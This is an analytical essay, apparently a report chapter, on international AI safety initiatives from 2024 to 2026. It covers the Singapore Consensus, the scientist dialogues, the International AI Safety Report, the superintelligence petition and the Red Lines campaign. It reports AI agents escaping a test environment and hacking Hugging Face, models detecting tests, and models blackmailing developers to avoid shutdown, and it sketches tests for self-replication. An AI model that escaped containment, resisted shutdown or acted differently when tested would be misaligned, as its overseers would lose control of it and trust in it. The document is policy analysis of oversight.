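Few other countries could have assembled this group. Teo reminded the first meeting that Singapore had worked with the United States to align their approaches to AI governance and had discussed AI safety with China in a 2024 policy dialogue. Singapore also has long experience organising countries that lack power on their own. According to *Closing Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the United Nations* (Teo, 2026), it convened the UN's Forum of Small States more than 30 years ago, and the forum has about 108 members.

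Teo spoke openly about Singapore's own interests at the second meeting. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), she said that her country could not outspend the largest investors in AI and would compete by being a place where people can trust the technology. She called safety "a vital aspect of our value proposition". She also worried that small countries were coming to depend on systems they could neither control nor fully inspect.

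The Consensus fits this strategy closely. Both editions begin by arguing that a trusted ecosystem lets people "embrace AI with confidence" and gives innovation the most room, and neither calls for a halt to AI development. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, later told the UN General Assembly that it was "too late to call for a halt" because two superpowers were competing and companies faced huge financial incentives, as Garekar (2026) reported in *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*.

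Scientists in Beijing and companies in California could therefore both support a research agenda, and Singapore, as host, could use it. Getting that support meant leaving aside the most contentious question, whether some systems should exist at all.

### Traces in money, tests and speeches

If the Consensus changed what researchers do, the change should show partly in funding. Teo told the second meeting that "offers of funding" had come in for the projects it had prioritised, but she didn't name any donors or amounts.

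Other funding is harder to connect to the Consensus. In January 2026 Singapore announced more than S$1 billion for public AI research between 2025 and 2030 (US-ASEAN Business Council, *Singapore Allocates SGD 1 Billion to Strengthen AI Research Ecosystem*, 2026), but the money is for fundamental and applied AI and for training people, a much wider purpose than safety. Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, invited proposals on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of frontier AI, with grants that could exceed $5 million (*Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*). One of its staff had attended the 2025 meeting and is a possible link between the Consensus and the request. However, the request's themes were common in the field well before that meeting, and the Consensus had compiled them from earlier agendas.

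It is also hard to tell whether the Consensus led to joint testing by safety institutes. The Singaporean and Korean institutes, both represented at the 2025 meeting, tested AI agents on 12 realistic office and customer-service tasks and found that an agent could complete a task correctly and still mishandle sensitive data. Singapore AISI's web page *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* summarises this work but does not credit the Consensus for it. It also describes a 2026 exercise in which participants from 14 countries tried to make AI applications leak data. Singapore had already run a regional exercise of this kind in 2024, before the Consensus existed.

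Official speeches provide the most direct evidence. In July 2026, Teo cited the Consensus at the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva as an answer to how much remains unknown about AI risks (*Transcript of Minister Josephine Teo's Intervention at the Global Dialogue*, 2026). Five months earlier, the moderator of a ministers' panel at the Delhi summit cited it as a sign of Singapore's leading position in AI governance, according to *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at AI Safety at the Global Level* (Teo, 2026). The moderator was an adviser to the International AI Safety Report, so the compliment came from the same circle of scientists.

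Later in the year, Singapore's leaders made proposals that closely resemble the Consensus. On 24 September the minister Tan Kiat How told a forum on relations with China that countries could regulate AI differently and still agree on evaluation, safeguards and incident reporting (Lee, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*, 2026). Singapore's chief AI officer, He Ruimin, who had contributed to the 2025 edition, spoke on a safety panel at the same forum. A month later Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents, modelled on incident reporting in aviation (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Participating countries would agree on categories of incident and secure ways to exchange information, then see what worked before considering anything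 larger.

The comparison with aviation and the idea of shared incident records both appear in the 2025 edition, and officials who had worked on the text were still in government, so some influence is plausible. But the comparison is common, and Wong might well have proposed the same pilot if the scientists had never met, because there was a more urgent reason to propose incident reporting in the autumn of 2026. That summer the public had learned that OpenAI agents had broken out of a test environment and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

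### A list without money or a ranking

One obvious objection to the Singapore Consensus is that a list of priorities with no budget or ranking changes very little, because researchers can find their existing work on it and carry on as before. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* justifies the meetings partly by the need to make the best use of limited resources, but allocating limited resources requires someone to rank the priorities.

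In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, IMDA staff write that the Consensus is "not merely a list of ideas". They say it gives governments a common language and a shared roadmap, encourages universities to take up advanced safety research, and will change as the technology does. The 2026 edition updates it by identifying a few priorities as critical and translating the research for policymakers, though its seven policy areas still contain more than 30 research directions.

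The 2026 edition also contains the best evidence for a stronger form of the objection, that some problems persist for reasons other than a lack of research. Bengio and colleagues write that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, and that better methods will not suffice without stronger incentives and accountability for developers. On child safety, they describe the science as comparatively mature and blame slow adoption and missing standards. Because the document excludes policy from its scope, it can do little about these problems beyond pointing them out.

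The reply is stronger where the science is missing, as with models that can tell when they are being tested. Regulators cannot require a reliable evaluation that nobody knows how to perform. A list that led even a few research groups to work on that problem would be worth the cost of two conferences.

The Singapore Consensus won attention and a place on the agenda of further meetings, though most of these drew people already interested in the subject. Its ideas also recur in official wording, but the clearest examples come from Singapore's government, which convened the meeting that produced it and had favoured testing and international cooperation beforehand. The offers of funding could become a public commitment once the donors and amounts are known. Showing that the Consensus changed conduct would require more specific evidence, such as a laboratory sharing a safety result with a competitor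 because of it.

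## Dialogues, reports and petitions by scientists

The researchers who met in Singapore avoided the question of which AI systems should never exist, though some of them had already answered it elsewhere. In the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a few dozen Chinese and Western experts meet in private, sign joint demands and present them to officials. The International AI Safety Report reviews the evidence at the request of governments and recommends no policy. The Statement on Superintelligence, launched in October 2025, is a one-sentence petition that anyone may sign.

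### Closed meetings of Chinese and Western scientists

Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, convened the first dialogue near Oxford in October 2023, shortly before the Bletchley summit. According to *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks*, a page by the research non-profit FAR.AI, two people who helped develop that meeting later founded the Safe AI Forum, which now runs the series. The dialogues are modelled on the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed nuclear weapons in private.

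Who signs the statements matters as much as what they say. The signatories in Beijing included the chief executive of Zhipu AI, the head of research at ByteDance and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister. A researcher at Anthropic signed in both Venice and Shanghai. International Dialogues on AI Safety's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists the names and summarises the demands up to 2025. The full text from the latest meeting is in Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

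| Meeting | Danger in focus | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, March 2024 | Systems that escape control or help build weapons | Prohibit systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, or enable weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Catastrophes that cross borders | Emergency agreements between states; safety guarantees from developers; money for research on safety and verification |
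| Shanghai, July 2025 | Deception by AI systems | Mandatory evaluation and monitoring; verifiable global red lines, with an international body; systems that are safe by design |
| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological attacks by non-state actors | Testing and delayed release under a legal compact; restricted access to dangerous capabilities; mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and RNA |

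The Venice statement came closest to describing enforcement. According to the text in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, its signatories wanted developers to show their own governments that no system would cross red lines like those set in Beijing. They also suggested that countries could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards.

The London statement focused on the misuse of AI. Its signatories predicted that people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year, and they gave the United States and China a particular responsibility for coordinating the response. Loss of control, the main worry in Beijing two years earlier, comes up at the end as one of the broader risks ahead. This is a retreat in one respect, but probably a sensible one. Neither government wants a terrorist group to design a pathogen, whereas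 a ban on self-improving systems would restrict their own companies. The London demands are also easier to act on, because officials can draft a rule about screening DNA orders but would struggle to draft one about systems that "seek power".

It is unclear whether these dialogues influenced policy. The organisers report that Chinese officials "expressed enthusiasm" about the Beijing statement, but polite hosts would have done so anyway. After the Shanghai dialogue the scientists met senior officials again, and the day after it ended Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in the same city, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* records. This timing is weak evidence of influence, because Li had already called human control over AI a red line at Davos in January 2024, two months before the scientists met in Beijing, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

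President Xi Jinping went further in July 2026, when he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". The quotation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the American research group MIRI. MIRI wants to show that China is open to an agreement, so its choice of evidence favours that conclusion. It traces China's willingness to discuss global AI governance back to at least 2017, six years before the first dialogue. China has set up its own AI safety institute, CnAISDA. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, says the government supports the institute mainly to take part in global discussions, and that the leadership's more immediate priority is economic growth through AI.

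In the West, the closest match to what Chinese scientists had signed is the statement that ministers agreed in Seoul in May 2024, ten weeks after the Beijing dialogue. Its examples of severe risk include models that deceive people or copy themselves without permission. However, the ministers could have taken these examples from safety testers, who had been checking models for such abilities since 2023. China did not join the agreement. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, cites the Oxford and Beijing statements, which shows little more than that officials noticed them.

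Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on planned American-Chinese talks about AI safety, reports that neither government has an institution that combines the skill to evaluate models with authority over national security and diplomacy. This is a serious obstacle to an official dialogue, and scientists cannot supply the missing institution. Their private dialogues may help the eventual negotiators understand each other, but nobody has published the notes that would show whether they do.

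### A report that governments commissioned

The countries at the Bletchley summit agreed to support a shared scientific report on what advanced AI can do and what might go wrong, and Bengio became its chair. *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (Bengio, 2024) set out preliminary findings in time for the Seoul summit. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), the first full edition, came out in January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. Britain's AI Security Institute runs the secretariat with Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded.

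More than 30 people write the report, and outside specialists comment on the early drafts. A combined draft then goes to senior scientists, companies, non-profits and an advisory panel with one nominee from each participating government. The writers decide which comments to use, and Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the result. The government nominees give only technical feedback, and governments do not approve the text line by line as they do the summaries of the UN's climate panel. A country that "backs" the report has therefore done little more than nominate a reviewer and allow its name to be printed.

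Thirty countries, including China and the United States, nominated representatives to the advisory panel for the 2025 International AI Safety Report, as did the EU, the UN and the OECD. The US nominee, Saif M. Khan, worked at the Department of Commerce. The writers finished the report in early December 2024, before President Trump returned to office.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists the same countries as the previous edition, except the United States. Bengio confirmed that American officials had commented on earlier drafts but declined to put their country's name to the final one. The administration gave no public reason, so it is unclear whether it objected to the findings or to international projects of this kind. Later that month, the United States endorsed the much blander Delhi declaration.

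The practical loss was small, because researchers at American universities still helped write the report, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft still reviewed it. OpenAI, which was not on the 2025 list of reviewers, joined them. Zhipu.ai, the only Chinese developer on that list, dropped out, although the Chinese government stayed on the panel. The symbolic loss was greater, because most of the companies the report concerns are American.

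Keeping the International AI Safety Report current has been difficult from the start. After the 2025 edition was written but before it was published, OpenAI released test results for its o3 model, including a score on an abstract-reasoning test that Bengio had believed was out of reach. Bengio had to add a note saying that the risk assessments predated these results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues therefore published a short update on capabilities in October 2025 (*International AI Safety Report 2025*), and Bengio and colleagues issued another on safeguards and risk management in November.

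The 2026 edition is also narrower. It drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, partly to avoid duplicating the work of the UN's new scientific panel, which Bengio co-chairs. Ministers who worry mainly about discrimination by algorithms now have less reason to read it. The remaining topics are closer to the advocates' own concerns, although they still include jobs and human autonomy.

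Governments have praised the report more readily than they have followed it. The technology ministers of Britain and France wrote in the 2025 foreword that "There will be no adoption of this technology without safety". Weeks later France hosted the summit that dropped the thresholds for severe risk. In a 2026 foreword, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, commended dangerous-capability thresholds and "if-then" commitments, under which a company promises specific safeguards if a model turns out to have a specific ability. The declaration from the summit that India hosted the same month contains neither. Because the report describes everyone's policies neutrally, every government can find something flattering in it. China Daily, a state newspaper, told readers that the report highlighted China's safety framework and the voluntary commitments of 17 Chinese companies.

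The most direct evidence of use comes from a panel on the report at the Delhi summit, recorded in Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026). Teo, Singapore's digital minister, said policymakers had to turn such findings into workable standards and laws, and warned that a badly aimed rule gives citizens a false promise of protection. Her example was a law requiring online services to remove harmful AI-generated images once notified, but Singapore had introduced it the previous year, so the 2026 edition cannot have prompted it. The other official on the panel, Adam Beaumont, directs the British institute that helps run the report's secretariat. His account of the institute's model testing does not show that the report changed the tests.

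Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench a rule that does not work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The UN panel's preliminary findings, released in July 2026, described the same difficulty in similar terms, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio had a leading role in both groups, so he is the obvious link. This is good evidence that the idea passed from one group to the other, but much weaker evidence that governments had adopted it.

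### The petition against superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute launched a petition on 22 October 2025 with the support of hundreds of public figures, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI “superintelligence”* (2025). The signatories want "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to be lifted only once scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and once there is "strong public buy-in". *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the institute, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

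The institute's 2023 letter called for a six-month pause, after which laboratories could have resumed training without proving anything. The new text puts the burden of proof on developers, who would have to wait until scientists and the public were satisfied, however long that took.

The institute also recruited far beyond computer science. Besides Bengio, Hinton and Russell, the signatories included Steve Bannon, a former Trump aide; Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser; Mike Mullen, formerly America's highest-ranking military officer; evangelical leaders; Prince Harry; and five Nobel laureates. The press release names no head of a frontier AI company, though some had signed the extinction statement of 2023. This weakens the complaint that the industry is using scientists to advertise its products. The number of signatures passed 15,000 on launch day, according to the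 Future of Life Institute, and soon exceeded 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety.

An American opinion poll accompanied the petition. In the poll, 64% of respondents said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% supported robust regulation, and 5% supported the existing state of unregulated development. Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the last figure to claim that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because respondents who did not support the status quo may have held various other views or had no opinion. The relevant figure for the petition is 64%, which is a clear majority, though the poll came from an organisation with a campaign to promote.

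Afterwards the institute moved further into popular politics. In February 2026 it announced a multimillion-dollar campaign for American state and federal rules. In March a coalition including the institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a set of principles for keeping people in charge of AI. The same month Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the institute on a form for reporting harm from AI companions and on training for crisis counsellors. The petition may have helped make the institute a more attractive partner, but it did not get Florida to act on superintelligence.

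No government has adopted the prohibition. After world leaders called for pacing and coordination at the UN in September 2026, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed their calls and asked for practical solutions. Three weeks later, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Hinton and Bengio, signed a letter with a much more limited request. They asked for an international body to set containment standards for AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents (Reuters, *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards*, 2026). Developers would at first keep such models cut off from outside networks, under independent oversight. The letter followed several incidents like that summer's Hugging Face break-in, in which models had escaped from poorly secured test environments. Four days before the letter, the EU's technology chief,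 Henna Virkkunen, had told Reuters that the AI Act was sufficient for such risks.

### Do these texts represent scientific opinion?

A petition's signatures don't show how many people refused to sign, ignored the request or never received it. Fifty thousand signatures, most of them from people who are not scientists, therefore don't show what share of AI researchers favours a prohibition. Only a survey of researchers chosen without regard to their views could measure that. Participants in the closed dialogues are an even more selective group because they attend by invitation.

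The texts are also not independent of one another. Bengio, Hinton and Russell all signed the superintelligence petition and statements from the dialogues, and all three worked on the International AI Safety Report. Yao and Zhang, two of the founders of the dialogues, were also senior advisers to the report. A politician who hears the same warning from a dialogue, a report and a petition may think that three groups of experts reached it separately, even though a handful of people took part in all three.

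The dialogues' organisers can fairly reply that a few dozen signatures are enough to show that senior Chinese and Western scientists can agree on red lines, whatever share of the field signed. The report's defence is that it included people who disagree with its chair. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, Princeton computer scientists known for doubting predictions of AI catastrophe, contributed as a writer and a senior adviser respectively. Their involvement does not prove that they accept its conclusions, since a disclaimer separates the text from the views of any individual contributor, but critics had a chance to correct it, which petitions do not offer. The 2025 edition also states that its experts "continue to disagree" on questions major and minor.

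Critics can fairly say that the petition gained broad support by being vague. The text does not specify who would judge whether scientists had reached a consensus, or how much public support would count as strong. Even its signatories describe it differently. In the press release, Tegmark said that experts want to "ban" superintelligence, while Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and amounted to a demand for adequate safety measures. Bannon and Rice presumably also disagree about which government should enforce it.

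Defenders can reasonably answer that a petition is not a bill, and that campaigners usually agree on a goal before they agree on how to achieve it. But the signatures are then evidence only of support for the goal, not of which law the signatories would accept. The London statement and the letter of October 2026 give legislators much more guidance, but have far fewer signatories.

The form of a text also affects how it describes the facts. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Ten weeks later Bengio and the other London signatories wrote that frontier systems could do in hours what takes expert teams weeks. New models and the word "reliably" each explain part of the difference. But a report that must satisfy reviewers from many governments tends to describe what systems do dependably,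 while people raising an alarm choose to describe what the best systems can do at all. Readers need both kinds of description and should know which one they are reading.

Some eminent researchers reject the premise. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the October letter and, according to Reuters, argues that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures rather than an existential risk. If he is right, a prohibition on superintelligence addresses the wrong problem. The letter's demands could still be sound, because badly secured test environments are an engineering failure and containment standards are a normal response to one. LeCun's objection is therefore much stronger against the petition than against the letter, or against the London proposals on cyberattacks, which would make sense even if no AI system ever escaped human control.

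### Why the report got furthest

The petition drew the most public attention, and the dialogues gave scientists rare access to Chinese officials. The report had the most political influence. Dozens of governments nominated reviewers for it, ministers signed its forewords, and a British minister cited it in Parliament. It has a secure place on the agenda, and its account of the evidence dilemma reappeared in a UN document. There is no documented case of any of the three leading to a binding rule or a change in conduct.

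Governments supported the report mainly because they had asked for it, which gave them a stake in it before it was written. Their nominees could also comment on drafts, which gave the report the legitimacy that Cash and colleagues consider necessary. Supporting it did not commit governments to any policy, because the report recommends none, whereas a government that endorses the dialogues or the petition has to take a position on their demands.

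This restraint limits what the report can achieve. At the Delhi panel, Bengio and Alondra Nelson, a senior adviser to the report and a former White House science official, said a layer was missing between the evidence and the law. Bengio suggested that scientists set out possible policies and their likely consequences, and leave the choice to politicians. That would be more useful to a minister with no scientific staff. It would also bring the report closer to advocacy, which might make it harder for some of the 29 remaining governments to keep their names on the list.

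## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025, a month before the petition against superintelligence, a different group of campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines as world leaders gathered in New York for the UN General Assembly. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines, or prohibitions, with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

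### The launch and the American response

CeSIA, The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley, organised the Global Call for AI Red Lines with 20 partner organisations. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, announced it at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary, according to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025). The organisers were due to present it three days later at AI Safety Connect, where Bengio warned about AI that develops beyond human control.

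More than 200 people and 70 organisations signed the call before its launch. The campaign's website now lists more than 90 organisations and more than 300 people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award. The organisers invite only signatories "of significant standing or achievement" and check each one, so the totals don't measure how many people agree with the call.

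The signatories include Ahmet Üzümcü, who once ran the international body that inspects chemical weapons sites, and Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. Gary Marcus and Kate Crawford, two well-known critics of the AI industry, signed alongside OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's head of information security, Jason Clinton. Pachocki and Clinton signed as individuals. Z.ai, the Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, signed as a company, which no leading American developer has done.

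Two days after the launch, at a Security Council debate on AI that South Korea had convened, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said the United States would "totally reject" any attempt by international bodies to govern AI or place it under "centralized control". He spoke a day before the General Assembly held its own, more general debate, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. In the same speech, Kratsios called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and said he wanted American AI to become the global benchmark, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*.

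Kratsios was rejecting UN governance in general, and there is no sign that he had the campaign in mind, but he did rule out an agreement policed by an international body. Axios (2025) concluded that the United States might stay out of any global agreement on handling AI disasters. The organisers have looked for common ground anyway. Their website cites the American AI Action Plan as a sign of progress because it calls for better ways to evaluate models, which governments could use to set thresholds. CSIS notes that the same plan makes countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies a key policy action.

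### Limits on people and limits on machines

The organisers divide red lines into those on uses, which restrict what people may do with AI, and those on behaviours, which restrict what an AI system may do, regardless of its instructions.

Impersonation illustrates the difference between red lines on use and red lines on behaviour. A line on use would forbid a fraudster from using an AI system to imitate a victim's daughter on the telephone. The system might still be able to do it, but giving the instruction would be an offence. A line on behaviour would require the developer to build a system that never claims to be human, even when a user asks it to. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article by supporters of the campaign on the OECD's AI policy site, compares behavioural lines to the safeguards that prevent nuclear meltdowns. A regulator would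 enforce a line on use mostly by catching offenders afterwards, whereas a line on behaviour would require a developer to show before release that its system complies.

The campaign's examples of forbidden uses include letting AI decide on a nuclear launch, killing people with weapons that no human meaningfully controls, social scoring, mass surveillance, and generating sexual images of children. Its examples of forbidden behaviours include an AI helping someone develop weapons of mass destruction or copying itself without permission. Another example is a ban on any system that people could not immediately shut down if they lost control of it.

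The organisers do not always classify the red lines consistently. For example, they list the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents as an AI behaviour, although it is a company that would release the agent.

Red lines on use have far more precedent. The EU's AI Act bans several uses, all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance in 2021, and the American and Chinese presidents agreed in 2024 that humans should control nuclear weapons. These measures do little about loss of control, because no one is using a system that has escaped its operators. The organisers tell sceptics that red lines on AI already exist, but this is true mainly of red lines on use, which matter less to their original cause.

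The call endorses none of these examples. The organisers say that definitions will have to come from "scientific-diplomatic dialogues". This is reasonable, since diplomats seldom welcome a finished list from a pressure group. Leaving the definitions open was probably also the only way to get so many signatures. People worried about engineered pandemics and people worried about police surveillance can both support red lines in general, but might well disagree about a specific list. The drawback is that governments can also praise red lines in general without giving anything up.

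### Turning one slogan into a rule

Autonomous self-replication is a good test of whether a red line can become a rule, because the campaign's supporters consider it one of the easier cases. The red line listed on the campaign's website would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organisers cite a forecast from Google DeepMind's 2024 evaluations that AI systems might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median estimate of 2027.

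A regulator would first need to define self-replication. Copying alone is harmless and happens constantly, as when a company runs many copies of a popular model or an agent starts other agents to share a task. The rule therefore has to be about permission. It might prohibit a system from moving its own weights to a computer that its operator has not approved and starting to run there. Self-improvement would need a separate rule, because engineers routinely use models to write code for training new ones, and it is hard to say when a model is improving itself.

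The word "capable" is more of a problem. Copying large files and renting servers are ordinary jobs for a programming agent, so a ban on the capability could outlaw many useful systems that have never tried to escape. A ban on replicating, or trying to, would target the real danger, but testers would then have to measure what a system tends to do when nobody has asked it to copy itself. A sensible rule might combine the two by requiring developers to submit any model that can replicate with help to an inspection that looks for unprompted attempts.

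No test can establish that a system meets a limit of zero attempts to cross a red line. If a system makes no attempt in *n* independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n* (from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 for the rate *p*). Showing a rate below one in a thousand therefore takes about three thousand trials without an attempt, and showing a rate below one in a million takes about three million. Even a rate of one in a million may be too high, since a model that completes a million tasks a day would still make about one attempt every day.

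To run the test, inspectors could build a closed imitation of a company's network, with dummy weights and a fake payment account. They would give the system long, ordinary tasks, announce during some of them that they were about to shut it down, and watch where it tried to send files. They would also hire skilled attackers to provoke it. The article on the OECD's site explains that random trials are insufficient because people deliberately search for "jailbreaks" (inputs that defeat a model's safeguards) and can find failures that random sampling would almost never hit.

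Such a test looks harder to carry out after 2026 than it did when the campaign began. Some models can tell when they are being tested, and the Hugging Face break-in showed that an inspector testing for escape needs containment that holds if the system tries to escape.

The organisers suggest that national regulators license and audit advanced systems, while an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets the procedures and checks compliance. They think the network of national AI safety and security institutes could help. The nuclear model is an imperfect fit because IAEA inspectors can measure a stock of uranium and notice if some is missing, whereas copying a file leaves the original in place. Inspectors of AI would have to rely on access logs, network records and data on how much computing power is in use, most of which the developer keeps.

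The organisers mention "severe penalties" without specifying any. The article points out that fines cannot deter irreversible harm, so the most important penalty would be to refuse a licence, before release, to any system that fails. If a released system made an attempt, the regulator could suspend it and warn other countries. The heaviest fines should probably be for hiding an attempt, because developers have little reason to report one if they expect the same fine for hiding it.

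A rule like this is conceivable, but governments could disagree about every part of it. It would also be narrow. A ban on agents copying themselves would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, where the agents' known offence was hacking another company.

### The planned route to an agreement

The campaign published a plan for reaching an agreement within its deadline. The organisers describe its steps as complementary pathways, though some build on others.

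| Step in the plan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| A coalition of willing states promotes red lines in the G7, G20 and BRICS | Diplomats attended workshops; no coalition formed around red lines is on record |
| The UN's Scientific Panel publishes a brief on clear and verifiable red lines | The panel released preliminary findings in July; no brief setting out such lines is on record |
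| States endorse initial red lines at the Delhi summit in February 2026 | They did not |
| The Global Dialogue produces an outcome document on red lines in Geneva in July 2026 | The Dialogue took place, but ended in a summary of the discussion rather than an agreed list |
| By the end of 2026, a General Assembly resolution invites treaty negotiations, or willing ministers launch them | Governments signed declarations in the autumn; no text opening negotiations on red lines is on record |

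The organisers made most progress on the first step. In six months they held six workshops in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris, and by their own count dealt with diplomats from more than twenty countries. Representatives of Britain, Brazil, India, Japan, Canada and the EU took part. France, which held the G7 presidency in 2026, named AI safety as a priority in February, and one of the Paris workshops carried the G7 label. All this put the subject on several agendas, but attending a workshop does not commit a government to anything.

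The Delhi summit, held less than five months after the launch, was the clearest failure. The organisers had hoped that states would turn the companies' Seoul commitments into shared thresholds there, but the summit's declaration does not mention risk. At the summit, Kratsios repeated his rejection of global governance and said AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralized control", Common Dreams reported.

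The Geneva step was a call for a global consultation to define the lines. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies and human rights groups, reported that participants at another Geneva meeting on AI governance complained that international forums let people talk but did not show how their contributions shaped the results. A campaign that relies on consultation to define its lines needs forums that do show this. The next Dialogue will be in New York in May 2027, according to UNRIC's *From AI to ‘killer robots’*, five months after the campaign's deadline.

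An enforceable agreement by 31 December was therefore not achievable. It had always looked unlikely, since diplomats spent more than a decade negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention, one of the treaties the organisers cite as encouragement. The organisers chose 2026 because they believed that the technology would keep advancing and that delay would leave fewer technical and political options. That is a reason to act quickly, but it does not show that governments could act that fast. The deadline may still have helped secure meetings with diplomats by giving them a reason to discuss the subject that year.

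The organisers also report that the same six dangers "surfaced independently" in every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. "Independently" is too strong, because the same campaign convened the workshops and all six dangers appear among the examples on its website. The result would be more persuasive if governments had drawn up their lists before meeting the organisers.

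The campaign's account of its political support also calls for caution. Under developments since the launch, its website says that leaders including Vice President Vance and Pope Francis have voiced support for binding international guardrails. But Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance had used his speech in Paris to warn other governments against tightening rules on American companies. A firmer result is that UNESCO devoted a subgroup of its network of civil society organisations and academics to red lines, and the subgroup has been refining possible lines since.

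### Volker Türk's speech and letter

Almost a year after the launch, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, used the campaign's central phrase at the opening of a Human Rights Council session in Geneva on 7 September 2026. In *HRC63*, Türk (2026) asked countries that host AI and countries in its supply chains to "come together around agreed red lines". He also wanted independent verification and closer cooperation on security within the industry. Governments were bringing competing proposals on AI to the same session, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026).

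Türk said he shared industry insiders' concern that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence, which human rights officials talk about less often than surveillance, discrimination and jobs. He also mentioned employment and democracy. He described AI that escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being turned off, as "too powerful". These examples are much closer to the advocates' fears than to the bans on social scoring that the UN had already endorsed.

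A week later Türk sent an open letter to states and AI developers, asking countries with frontier AI companies to verify what the companies' systems can do and to make the companies report serious incidents and assess their effects on human rights. Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reports that he wanted the United States and China to align their approaches so that competition did not weaken standards. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes an appeal to states and companies to work through multilateral forums. Neither account mentions red lines. The letter's requests are easier to act on than the phrase in the speech, because a parliament can require incident reports without first deciding which systems should never exist.

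The campaign could have influenced Türk. The timing fits, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland who signed the call and once held Türk's post, is a possible intermediary. But his use of the phrase "red lines" is not strong evidence of influence, because the phrase is common. China's premier and the scientists at the Beijing dialogue had both spoken of red lines in early 2024.

AI incidents are also a strong rival explanation for Türk's call for red lines. The Nightly's *UN rights chief Volker Turk warns artificial intelligence could pose ‘existential risk’* reported that his spokeswoman said the Hugging Face incident suggested AI capabilities were advancing faster than the safeguards. Stanciuc (2026), in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, also connects the example of AI escaping a test environment to that incident, and notes that several laboratories had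 published evaluations in which models behaved like blackmailers. Most likely, the incidents prompted Türk to speak, and years of advocacy by this campaign and others had made "red lines" the obvious term to use.

After the speech but before Türk sent the letter, an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning on 8 September, and the company's chief executive called on the industry to "pace the frontier". These events may explain why the letter received attention. Türk welcomed the industry's proposal and said that governments also had to regulate. His office can press governments to do so but cannot compel them.

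### Vagueness, verification and absent powers

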